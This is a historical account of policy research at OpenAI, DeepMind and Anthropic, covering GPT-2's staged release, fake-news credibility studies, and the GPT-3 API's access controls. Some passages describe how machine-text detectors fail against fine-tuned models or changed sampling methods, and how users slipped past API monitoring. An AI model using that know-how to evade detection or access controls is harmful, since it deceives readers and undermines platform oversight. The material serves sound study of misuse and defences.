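# Policy research teams inside OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic before 2023

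## Which labs had policy research teams, and who worked in them?

Between 2017 and 2022, the artificial intelligence (AI) developers OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic employed people to study the effects and governance of AI. These employees wrote papers on how a company should release an AI system, how outsiders could check its claims, how to measure progress in the field, and what governments should do. Policy research teams differ from a company's lobbyists, who promote its interests to governments, and from its technical safety researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as intended. In practice these jobs overlapped, and some people did more than one.

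Much of the work concerned language models, systems that learn to predict text from a very large collection of it and can therefore also write. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model and alter it. A developer can instead keep the weights on its own computers and let outside software send requests through an application programming interface (API), so it can set conditions and cut users off. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). OpenAI estimated that the compute used to train the leading systems had grown about 300,000-fold in the six years from 2012. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, cited that figure when it interviewed OpenAI's policy staff in February 2019. The need to pay for compute explains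 much of the labs' corporate history.

### The companies

DeepMind, a British start-up, was about four years old when Google bought it in January 2014. Google did not disclose the price, which press reports put at $400 million to $500 million (AFP, *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*, 2014). DeepMind had around 50 employees and no commercial product, according to Kopytoff's *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race* (2014). For years, DeepMind refused to tell The Guardian who sat on its internal ethics board or what the board discussed, whereas the policy researchers of the following years published their work.

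OpenAI began as a reaction to corporate research of this kind. On 11 December 2015, it introduced itself as a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Donors including Sam Altman and Elon Musk had pledged $1 billion. OpenAI promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and to share any patents with the world.

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, a short statement of principles for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI declared that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. It also promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two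 years. OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing in future, while making it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. The Charter also said that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough, and that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence the effects of AGI. On this view, the policy researchers' influence depended on OpenAI's technical lead in the race whose dangers they studied.

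Staying in the lead was expensive. Musk, the largest early donor, left the board in February 2018 and reduced his commitment, and Fortune (2019) judged that the non-profit was at a distinct disadvantage to corporate labs whose parent companies owned cloud computing businesses. On 11 March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, controlled by the non-profit's board. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The company said it was then working only on new technology, not commercial products. Four months later, when Microsoft invested $1 billion, OpenAI (2019) said it would license some of its technology to cover its costs,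 with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercialising it.

Both the structure and the Charter's language have since changed. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, an OpenAI Foundation now appoints the directors of the company OpenAI Group. A secondary account, index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, reports that OpenAI's 2026 principles shift from commitments by OpenAI itself towards suggestions for the whole industry.

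Anthropic's leaders, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, had been OpenAI's vice-president of research and its vice-president of safety and policy, and at least nine other OpenAI employees joined them (AI Business, *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*, 2021). When Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding on 28 May, it described a programme of technical research into reliable and interpretable models and did not mention policy research. Anthropic had around 40 people by its second funding round, in 2022.

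### The people

Jack Clark, who ran policy at OpenAI, was a former journalist who had covered distributed computing for The Register and neural networks for Bloomberg, according to his profile at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre where he held a fellowship. He also wrote a weekly newsletter, Import AI, and helped produce the AI Index, which tracks progress in AI. Miles Brundage joined from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, while finishing a doctorate in the social study of science and technology. Amanda Askell had a doctorate in philosophy from New York University, with a thesis on infinite ethics. Cullen O'Keefe arrived in August 2019, three months after graduating from Harvard Law School.

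Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics at the University of Toronto, advised the team and wrote with Askell and Brundage about cooperation between developers. Irene Solaiman was the lead author of OpenAI's 2019 report on release strategies for language models, and Gretchen Krueger co-wrote the 2020 report on verifying developers' claims.

At DeepMind, Verity Harding and Sean Legassick led DeepMind Ethics & Society, which opened in 2017. Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher, wrote there about whose values an AI system should follow. He later worked on a classification of the harms of language models, with Laura Weidinger as lead author. Clark left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, and Askell moved there too. Deep Ganguli, who had been at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, led much of Anthropic's early work on the social effects of its models. Brundage stayed at OpenAI and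 became head of policy research. He now directs a non-profit that promotes third-party auditing of advanced AI, according to CNAS's *Dr. Miles Brundage*.

The policy teams were small. OpenAI LP had around 100 employees in March 2019, divided among capabilities, safety and policy, and gave no separate figure for policy. The teams also recruited from a small circle. Brundage remained a research associate of the Oxford institute after joining OpenAI, and O'Keefe, who had interned there, kept an affiliation with its governance centre. Academic co-authors on a company paper therefore sometimes already knew the company's staff.

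| Year | Company events | Main policy papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | OpenAI publishes its Charter | *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (universities, OpenAI and others) |
| 2019 | OpenAI forms a capped-profit company; Microsoft invests $1 billion | *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (OpenAI); *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (OpenAI and partners) |
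| 2020 | OpenAI opens its API | *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (DeepMind); *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (OpenAI and many others) |
| 2021 | Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic | *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Clark, with Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge); *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models* (DeepMind) |
| 2022 | Anthropic grows to about 40 people | *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Anthropic); *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Anthropic) |

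### Research, lobbying and safety work

Clark told 80,000 Hours that technology companies usually send government a lobbyist or former politician who "speaks policy", and that person talks to someone at head office who "speaks tech", which leaves both less well informed than they could be. He saw his own job differently and called himself a translator. He spent about half his time explaining technical trends to officials, who plan four or five years ahead but rarely hear a coherent account of where a technology will be by then. Under this division of labour, Brundage and Askell produced most of the underlying ideas and occasionally talked to policymakers.

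The distinction is real, but it concerns what the visitor knows, and a company pays for the visit either way. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) made mostly general requests to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives: more doctoral fellowships, a federal agency tasked with measuring AI, and perhaps a revival of Congress's defunct Office of Technology Assessment. He also argued that ethical norms among developers could provide checks and balances "without the need for hard laws" and spare the country "reactive regulation", although he expected these norms to become templates for law eventually. A company lobbyist could have made the same argument. Clark's title at the hearing was Strategy and Communications Director, and a year later he was answering TechCrunch's questions about the capped-profit structure.

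On an online forum, O'Keefe divided the policy team's work into advocacy inside OpenAI, research for publication, and advocacy towards governments and industry. He spent most of his own time on the first two. By August 2022 the company had separated policy research more clearly from work with governments. In SuperDataScience's interview *A.I. Policy at OpenAI* (2022), Brundage described policy research as a sort of "internal think tank" and mentioned a separate public policy team that talked to governments, although his own team's evidence informed those talks.

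Policy research also overlapped with technical safety work. Askell listed the intersection of policy and safety among her main interests in 2019, and Daniela Amodei's post at OpenAI had covered both. In 2022 Brundage's team organised tests of DALL·E 2, a system that generates images from descriptions, to find its biases and possible misuses. Engineers could then use the team's findings to change the training data or filter users' requests.

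### Why a company would pay for it

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told The Next Web in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines with real intelligence* (2018) that there were well-established norms for building a strong technical laboratory, but little precedent for an organisation that wanted the long-term effects of the technology to go well. OpenAI had therefore built its policy team "from scratch" alongside its other two teams.

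The staff gave more specific reasons in the 80,000 Hours interview. Brundage saw a collective action problem, in which all developers would gain if they all cooperated but each expects to do better by not cooperating. He wanted to find technical and social ways to build trust between companies and between countries. Askell said that people in a lab who build a system with good intentions easily fail to think about someone who would misuse it, so somebody has to do that deliberately. Clark wanted formal channels between labs in case one of them produced a surprising result. In the meantime he relied on personal contacts, which he compared to the Wright Brothers' aircraft held together with sticky tape.

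There were also outside pressures. Clark described how employees at Google, Amazon and Microsoft had protested against military and facial-recognition work, just as legislators were starting to draft bills on fake images. Companies facing such conflicts have practical reasons to employ people who can anticipate them. Brundage later gave a commercial reason, telling SuperDataScience that a language model that follows instructions is both safer and easier to sell, though he did not think anyone should rely on safety and commercial appeal always coinciding.

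Journalists paid more attention to the money. In April 2018 The Next Web welcomed OpenAI's non-profit status because, in its view, the organisation had no shareholders to please. In March 2019 TechCrunch wrote that readers would now be "much more justified in attributing a profit motive" to OpenAI's work. The remark was about the company's research in general, but OpenAI employees also wrote the policy papers, and doubts about the papers' independence date from this change in status.

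### The Malicious Use report

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018, came before most of this. It had 26 authors from several institutions, including Clark. Brundage, then still at Oxford, and Shahar Avin of Cambridge were listed first. The paper examined how criminals, hostile states and other attackers could misuse AI that already existed or soon would. Clark gave Congress some of the examples: off-the-shelf AI that strengthens known hacking techniques, synthetic media that make a targeted attack more convincing, and a cleaning robot converted to deliver a bomb. The underlying difficulty was dual use. A technique that finds tumours in X-rays can also help to track or target people. Traditional export-style controls did not seem to Clark to fit such techniques, because they are software that spreads easily and runs on ordinary hardware.

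The report recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers on preventing misuse, that researchers take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, that the field borrow best practices from disciplines with longer experience of such problems, and that more kinds of people join the discussion. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed three of OpenAI's staff for 80,000 Hours, found these recommendations very high-level. Brundage largely agreed. He said that with 26 authors and little evidence on which threats were the most serious, some abstraction was unavoidable and some of the advice would probably turn out to be mistaken.

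Wiblin also raised a deeper objection, asking what AI added when snipers could already kill from a distance and phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords) was already very easy. Clark and Askell answered that many crimes are rare because they take some effort, and that if phishing became a hundred times cheaper, different people would take it up and do far more of it. The reasoning is sound, but the hundredfold figure was an illustration, and nobody in the conversation had data on how attackers were using AI. Brundage admitted that he and his colleagues were "flying in the dark" about the most likely misuse of text generators, because they had no good record of what people did with the weaker systems already in circulation. It was also unclear whether defenders could use the same technology to keep up, and Clark suspected that the outcome might depend on which side had the bigger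 computer.

The recommendation that AI organisations explore different ways of publishing their work led OpenAI to try one. On the day of the interview, it released a small version of its new language model, GPT-2, and held back the large one.

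## What did the staged release of GPT-2 find?

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights), compared with 117 million in its 2018 predecessor. Given a few lines of text, GPT-2 could continue them in the same style. Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which is based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, reproduces the sample that OpenAI used to show this. From two sentences about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, the model invented a biologist named Jorge Pérez, of the University of La Paz, who had found them, and it gave the unicorns four horns. GPT-2 often needed several tries to produce a passage this good.

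AI researchers normally publish a model along with its paper so that others can check the results and build on them. In February 2019 OpenAI published the GPT-2 paper and a version of the model about a twelfth of the full size, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the model to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", and it quoted the line in its Charter predicting that it would publish less. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

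At first OpenAI did not promise to release larger models and said only that it would discuss the strategy again in six months. In May it updated the announcement and named its approach staged release, which meant gradually publishing a family of models, with time after each step to study the effects. By November all four sizes were public.

| 2019 | Size of model released | What OpenAI published with it |
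|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and a blog post |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, part of the training data and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | The first version of a report on the release and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report, a stronger detector and fuller documentation of the model's biases |

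*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained why OpenAI released the models in stages. Larger models write more coherently, so OpenAI could use its experience with a small one to inform its decision about the next, while researchers and the public had time to prepare. The method assumes that how people use a small model indicates how they will use a larger one. This is a weakness, because OpenAI held back the larger models out of concern that they might do well what the smaller ones did badly.

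### The outside partners

OpenAI gave four outside groups early access to the larger models. Researchers at Cornell University studied whether readers believe false news written by GPT-2, and the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied how extremists might use the model. The November report included results from both groups, but the other two were still working. The University of Oregon was developing prompts to expose the model's biases. The University of Texas at Austin was studying whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after someone had trained the model further on specialised text, and whether a detector made for one model would work on another.

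Under the agreement, partners could use the model only for approved, non-commercial research and could not pass it on. They had to update OpenAI every four weeks and show it any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds. The agreement limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's. These terms let OpenAI share a model it considered risky, but they also gave the company a veto over research that would help justify its own release decision. Solaiman and colleagues mention no use of the veto. The Cornell and Middlebury researchers also co-authored OpenAI's report, so they were not outside reviewers of it.

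### Whether readers believed the stories

Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell, ran the reader studies with Miles McCain of Politiwatch, a transparency organisation. They gave GPT-2 the first sentence or two of a New York Times article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had it generate the rest. People recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read either the original or a GPT-2 version and rated how credible it was. About 500 people took part for each model size.

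Readers judged stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger models the figure was around 75%, statistically similar to that for the real New York Times article. When OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model in August, it cited one group of readers in which the figures were 72% for GPT-2 and 83% for the Times.

These percentages describe GPT-2 at its best, because a person had picked out the stories. It is unclear how strict the selection was. According to one footnote in the OpenAI report, the researchers kept the most readable three or four of every 20 stories, but according to another, they kept the best two or three of every 25. The stories therefore came from between the top 8% and the top 20% of GPT-2's output.

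Kreps, McCain and Brundage later published the experiments in a political science journal as *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020). In the appendix, they explain that they wanted to imitate a propagandist with time to spare, so they removed stories with bad grammar, factual errors or sudden changes of topic. One rejected story switched from North Korea to a recipe for green Easter cake. The appendix also lists two factual errors as grounds for rejection, a congressman who chairs a non-existent committee and the claim that "DPRK" stands for the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Yet both errors appear in stories that, according to the same appendix, were shown to readers of the smallest model's work. About two-thirds of those readers still called what they read credible, which may be due as much to inattentive reading as to good writing.

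OpenAI had originally worried about cheap text in large quantities, and selecting stories by hand did not fit that concern. In October 2019 Kreps and McCain ran a follow-up without hand selection. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model, and a short program removed advertisements, newsletter prompts and unfinished last sentences. For each model, roughly 200 people each read a different story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the three ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

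The average score was 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full one. Only the first increase was statistically significant, though the full model did receive slightly more perfect scores, 19 against 14. OpenAI had already released the 774-million model, so these results were evidence that releasing the full one would add little to the risk from false news.

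In their comments, readers often noticed that a story contradicted itself or lacked sources, and then explained the problem away. Some thought a story was fake news, but none said that a machine might have written it. However, the questionnaires asked whether a story was credible, not who wrote it, so the published paper's conclusion that people are "largely incapable of distinguishing" AI text from human text goes further than the answers support. All the North Korea stories also opened with a real sentence from the Times, which must have made them more believable. The follow-up had no human-written story for comparison, so its scores rank the three models but don't show how close any of them came to the credibility of a newspaper story.

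In another experiment, 1,506 people read stories about migrants travelling to the US border. Some stories came from the Huffington Post, the Associated Press or Fox News, and others were GPT-2's continuations of those outlets' opening sentences. Kreps and colleagues found that party loyalty affected which stories people thought credible, but that reading them did little to change their views on policy. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain argued that propagandists often want to harden existing opinions, or to produce so much noise that citizens stop listening. If so, the danger comes from the volume of text, which a survey of single articles cannot measure.

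Later research on whether readers believe AI-written text has had similar results. In *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025), participants trusted false articles by AI and by human writers equally, whether the subject was climate change, gender or vaccines.

### Imitating extremists

The Middlebury researchers collected manifestos, speeches and political books from four ideologies (white supremacism, jihadist Islamism, Marxism-Leninism and anarchism) and fine-tuned, or further trained, a separate copy of GPT-2 on each ideology's texts. They then asked each copy to complete a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world and gathered about 50 answers from each.

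The copies quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources, and software that sorts documents by topic could largely separate the answers by ideology. But some answers did not fit the ideology. The white-supremacist copy, for example, called for the destruction of Christianity, apparently because one of its sources had summarised arguments against Christianity in order to rebut them. The researchers admitted that they had no good way to score ideology and had used characteristic words as a substitute. Their results show that a small group with a modest amount of text could make GPT-2 sound like a movement's propaganda. The researchers had planned a survey to test whether the text would win over a recruit or fool someone who knew the movement, but they had not yet run it.

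### Detection by software

Software might spot machine-written text more reliably than readers could. The detector that OpenAI published in May counted words and pairs of words and learned which counts were typical of GPT-2. It was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest model, but only 74% of the time on text from the largest.

Accuracy also depended on the user's choice of sampling method, the rule for picking each word from the probabilities the model gives to every possible next word. The figures above are for text sampled directly from those probabilities. With top-k sampling, which here limited the choice to the 40 most likely words, the same detector scored between 93% and 97%. A third method, nucleus sampling, draws from the most likely words up to a set total probability, so the number of candidates varies from one word to the next.

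For the November release, OpenAI built a stronger detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. It recognised text from the full GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy, but could fail badly when text was sampled differently from its training data. A version trained on the full model's top-k text scored 99% on other top-k text but about 50%, no better than chance, on text drawn from the model's unrestricted probabilities. Training on nucleus-sampled text from the full model largely solved this problem, with scores of 94% to 97% across all three sampling methods. The detector also needed about 70 English words to pass 90% accuracy, and many social media comments are shorter.

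In these tests half the passages were real and half were fake, so guessing would have scored 50%. The proportions on a real website are very different. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds of text, and one post in 100 comes from a machine. Out of 10,000 posts, it will flag 95 of the 100 fakes but also 495 of the 9,900 genuine posts, so about five in six flagged posts will be genuine. With 99.9% accuracy, about nine in ten flagged posts would be machine-written. OpenAI made the same point in August, estimating that a working detector would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy on many kinds of generated text.

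An adversary would also try to avoid detection. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of an early detector fell to 76%. The accuracy of Grover, a public detector, also dropped steeply when the Middlebury team tried it on its extremist texts, although the sample was small. But Grover almost never mistook human writing for machine writing, so even one or two flagged posts in a hundred from the same network would be good grounds for suspicion. Checking a network's posts together is a more realistic use of a detector than judging single posts. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that platforms would still need other evidence, such as how fast an account writes and how many accounts share an internet address.

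### Looking for misuse

OpenAI also looked for people who were trying to misuse GPT-2. It divided them into three tiers:

- People with few skills and little money, who may have a political motive or simply be curious. The standard example is the internet users who taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to post offensive messages.
- People with moderate programming skills who could build a tool, such as a program that fills forums with spam.
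- Advanced persistent threats, a term from computer security for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, often working for a state.

For the first two tiers, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. It found people discussing misuse but no evidence of actual misuse. Those people seemed to understand little about machine learning, and they had mostly lost interest by mid-May. OpenAI thought that press coverage of its February announcement had prompted the discussion, so its warning about misuse may have contributed to the interest in it. By November, OpenAI had also seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but it had not seen any code for doing so.

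Monitoring public forums could not detect misuse by the most capable groups, because they do not plan there. Solaiman and colleagues considered these groups the most likely to have both the resources and the motivation to misuse GPT-2. OpenAI said it could not devote significant resources to fighting them and left the task to governments and specialist companies. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but did not say which governments or for what purpose. The report's finding of "minimal evidence of misuse" therefore covers only the less capable tiers. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this, and claimed only that the threat from those tiers was less immediate than they had thought.

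They were more worried about what would happen once the tools became easier to use. It was still difficult to get GPT-2 to produce convincing messages without close supervision, but they expected someone eventually to offer a public interface that would let unskilled users do it. OpenAI opened its own API the following year.

### What the delay could show

The absence of visible misuse has at least three possible explanations. The delay may have given platforms and researchers time to prepare. GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to interest criminals, in which case an immediate release would have done no harm either. Or misuse may have happened where OpenAI could not see it. Distinguishing the first two explanations would require a similar model released in full at the start, and OpenAI had no such case. OpenAI also did not say in advance how much misuse, or what result from a partner, would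 stop the next release. In August it said only that such findings could change its plans.

Much of the research did not depend on staging. Kreps and McCain needed GPT-2's stories, and the Middlebury team needed a copy to fine-tune, but both could have worked under the sharing agreement even if OpenAI had never published a medium-sized model. The intermediate releases added experience of ordinary use. Developers built games, chatbots, and tools for completing computer code and correcting grammar, which gave OpenAI evidence of benefits to weigh against the risks. Shevlane sees the novelty of staged release in letting a lab watch how people use one version before it decides about the next. Scientific publishing has no equivalent, since researchers have no further control over a result once it is in print.

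### Objections and replications

Many AI researchers had disliked the decision from the start. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, recalls that academics called OpenAI's warnings overblown or disingenuous, and that some suspected a publicity stunt. An AI publication printed an open letter asking OpenAI to release the model. OpenAI had made this suspicion more plausible by demonstrating the model to selected news outlets when other researchers could not examine it.

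In August 2019, several critics gave their views in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised the idea of gradual release but doubted "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had helped build Grover, a text generator and detector, and had also released it in stages. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that staging had achieved little for GPT-2 because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent.

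Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate of Brown University, argued that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. He said large language models were the best tools for recognising their own output. OpenAI's results only partly support him. RoBERTa, which cannot write like GPT-2, detected GPT-2's text better than a GPT-2 model of equal capacity did. Detectors need examples of the large model's output to learn from, but OpenAI had published such examples in May. Cohen's argument is stronger for fine-tuned copies, which were the hardest to detect and which nobody can make or study without the weights.

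Cohen had already acted on his view by training a model similar to GPT-2 with Aaron Gokaslan, also of Brown. They published it in August 2019, partly to show that it could be done. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, built his own version and announced in June that he would publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. By then, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large.

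Some other organisations followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face withheld some of its language models, and AI21 Labs released only a version the same size as the GPT-2 models already public. But a single capable group could make such a model public even if most developers held back. According to Shevlane, keeping models private is difficult because nearly all the necessary knowledge is already public, and researchers are spread across many universities and companies with no authority over them all. Solaiman and colleagues had not known in February how soon other labs would have a comparable model, and they later struggled to find out how far the replications had got. Their report's three recommendations were better communication between labs, frameworks for weighing risks against benefits, and ways for outsiders to share in risk analysis.

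OpenAI's defenders mostly justified the staged release as preparation for future models. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society body that included OpenAI, called the release "a useful experiment" that had shown how many details a lab must get right. Clark told MIT Technology Review that anyone who hopes to build AGI will need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if there are none, "you have to generate" the evidence. This is a good reason to practise on a model that may turn out to be harmless, but it doesn't answer the complaint about hype, because OpenAI could have practised without presenting GPT-2 to journalists as a danger.

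### Later judgments

Five years later Clark, by then at Anthropic, was more critical of the forecasts. In an essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), he wrote that the predicted harms do tend to arrive, but that he and others had "a poor record" of judging when, on what scale and how severely. He saw this as a serious problem for anyone using imagined future risks to justify present policy, and warned that governments rarely give back powers. He still supported one of the original proposals, that governments should systematically monitor the capabilities and spread of AI. According to Willison, when Clark wrote the essay, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class from scratch for about $20.

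In a March 2025 post on its approach to safety, OpenAI attributed the staged release of GPT-2 to a belief that AGI would arrive in one sudden leap. People who expect a leap can only practise for it, the company argued, so they treat present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI now expected gradual progress and favoured iterative deployment, which means releasing systems step by step and learning from how people use them.

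Brundage, who had left OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting history. He wrote that the 2019 release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He said none of the caution was based on a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly.

The documents of 2019 mostly support him. In February, OpenAI gave deception, bias and abuse as its reasons, and the report that followed was about spam, propaganda and detection. OpenAI's version also has some basis, since the company announced only a partial release in February and the steps came later. Clark had also openly defended the release as practice for AGI, though practising for a powerful technology doesn't require expecting it to appear suddenly.

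Brundage's larger concern was the burden of proof. He wrote on X that the post treated safety concerns as alarmist unless there was "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", and he called this a very dangerous attitude towards advanced AI. GPT-2 is a weak precedent for that attitude, because the search for misuse in 2019 could not have found the most capable attackers. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, told Nolan that learning from each release works best when the next system is only slightly different, and that he was not convinced OpenAI's future systems would be.

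## Why did OpenAI replace model release with access through an API?

OpenAI described GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, in a paper in May 2020 but did not publish the model's weights. On 11 June it opened an API, its first commercial product. The API was the kind of easy interface that OpenAI had expressed concern about in its GPT-2 report, but it had controls.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API over open release. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were too large for most organisations to run, so an API would let smaller businesses use them. OpenAI could also narrow or withdraw access if a use turned out to be harmful, which it could not do once people had downloaded a model.

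GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. It could attempt a new task from a few examples typed into the prompt. Given "sea otter" with its French translation, followed by "cheese", it was supposed to answer "fromage". To adapt GPT-2 to a task, developers had usually needed their own copy to train further. With GPT-3, they could often write a prompt instead, which made it practical for many different products to share one model on one company's machines.

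### The risks OpenAI described

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) included a long discussion of possible harms. It also reported a test that the GPT-2 studies had lacked, in which people in the United States judged whether a person or a machine had written a news article. For articles of about 200 words, they were right 86% of the time when the machine was a deliberately bad model and 52% of the time when it was the largest GPT-3 model. Guessing would have scored 50%. The GPT-3 figure was also 52% for articles of about 500 words. These figures leave out "I don't know" answers. People judged the most deceptive article, a report on a split in the United Methodist Church, correctly only 12% of the time.

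OpenAI had also kept watching forums where people discuss disinformation and computer fraud. It had seen few experiments with language models since spring 2019, and no successful deployments. This time OpenAI consulted professional threat analysts about state-backed groups, and they saw no discernible change in those groups' operations since GPT-2. The analysts thought language models might not yet be worth a large investment, because their output was hard to steer and nobody had shown convincingly that they beat existing methods. Even a propaganda bot that writes nonsense only 1% of the time needs a person to check its posts. OpenAI expected later models to be reliable enough to attract more interest from attackers.

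The evidence of bias was more immediate. OpenAI gave GPT-3 prompts such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations and compared how likely male and female words were to come next. Male words were more likely for 83% of the occupations. Adding "competent" before the job title roughly doubled the average lean towards men on the paper's logarithmic scale, while adding "incompetent" hardly changed it. In GPT-3's text about religions, "violent" and "terrorism" were among the 40 words most associated with Islam. Brown and colleagues called the analysis preliminary. They noted that in a similar test on race, their prompts had pushed the model to write about race, so the results did not show how often such text would appear in ordinary use.

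*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin et al., 2021) reports that participants in a workshop on GPT-3 suggested addressing such biases by changing the training data, filtering the output with a second model, and running wider bias tests before deployment. One difficulty was that people usually judge bias in relation to a particular use, and GPT-3 was not tied to one. By offering the model through an API, OpenAI could require customers to say how they would use it, which it would not have learned if it had published the weights.

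### Control through the API

At first people had to apply for access, and by September 2020 OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications. Anyone who wanted to launch a product built on GPT-3 had to pass a second review. OpenAI asked who the users would be, how the developer would deal with misuse, and how open-ended the product was. The last question mattered because a product that lets users generate any text they like effectively gives GPT-3 to people OpenAI has not vetted. Developers could reduce the risk by limiting the length or topic of the output, filtering it, or having a person check it.

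The usage rules prohibited products that posted on social media, served political purposes, produced adult content, or dealt with people in sensitive settings such as psychiatry and credit checks. OpenAI staff sometimes asked a developer for a login and tried to misuse the product themselves. By March 2021 GPT-3 was generating an average of 4.5 billion words a day, too many for staff to read, so OpenAI built software to flag suspect text, including a classifier for political content. A staff member told Shevlane that most developers could be assumed to be "well-intentioned but lazy", and that OpenAI therefore offered them safety tools that were easy to adopt.

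OpenAI also had to prevent copying. A rival can train its own model on another model's answers, and the training goes faster if the rival can also see the probabilities the other model assigns to possible next words. The API therefore showed only the five most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) by default, and OpenAI gave each user a quota.

In April 2021 it emerged that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI's monitoring detected this, and the company asked the game's makers to add a filter. Players complained about privacy and false alarms, such as when the filter flagged the phrase "8-year-old laptop". OpenAI had prepared for political misuse, but according to one staff member this case somewhat surprised the company.

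OpenAI's monitoring missed Liam Porr, a Berkeley student who persuaded a doctoral student with access to run his prompts in the summer of 2020. For two weeks, Porr published about one GPT-3 self-help article a day without saying that a machine had written them, then stopped by choice. One reached the top of Hacker News, a popular technology forum. An API provider can see everything the model writes, but often not how people use it. Porr's text itself broke no rules, and he pointed out to Shevlane that OpenAI could not see where it would end up.

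### Structured access

In *Structured access* (2022), Shevlane gave this way of sharing models a name and a general rationale. Under structured access, a developer lets people use an AI system on certain conditions without giving them the system itself. The aim is to keep dangerous capabilities out of general reach while leaving the safe ones available. The developer therefore has to restrict what people do with the system and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it.

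Shevlane argues in his thesis that the API improved on staged release in two ways. First, it gave OpenAI more precise control, because the company could approve one product and refuse another even if both used the same model. Staged release was less precise. GPT-2 could write both poems and propaganda, and holding back the large version withheld both. Developers can rarely remove the harmful part of a model before publishing it. Microsoft tried something similar when it published most of its chatbot DialoGPT but left out the code that retrieves its replies. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but users who found a substitute online could use it without restriction.

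The second advantage was that OpenAI could revise its decisions after release. The Collingridge dilemma, named after the scholar David Collingridge, is that people usually learn what a technology does to society only after it has become too widespread to withdraw. OpenAI could not reverse any step of a staged release. With the API, it could offer the largest model at once, observe its use directly, and tighten the rules later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this case for iterative deployment in 2021, saying that nobody could make a powerful system safe in isolation and then switch it on.

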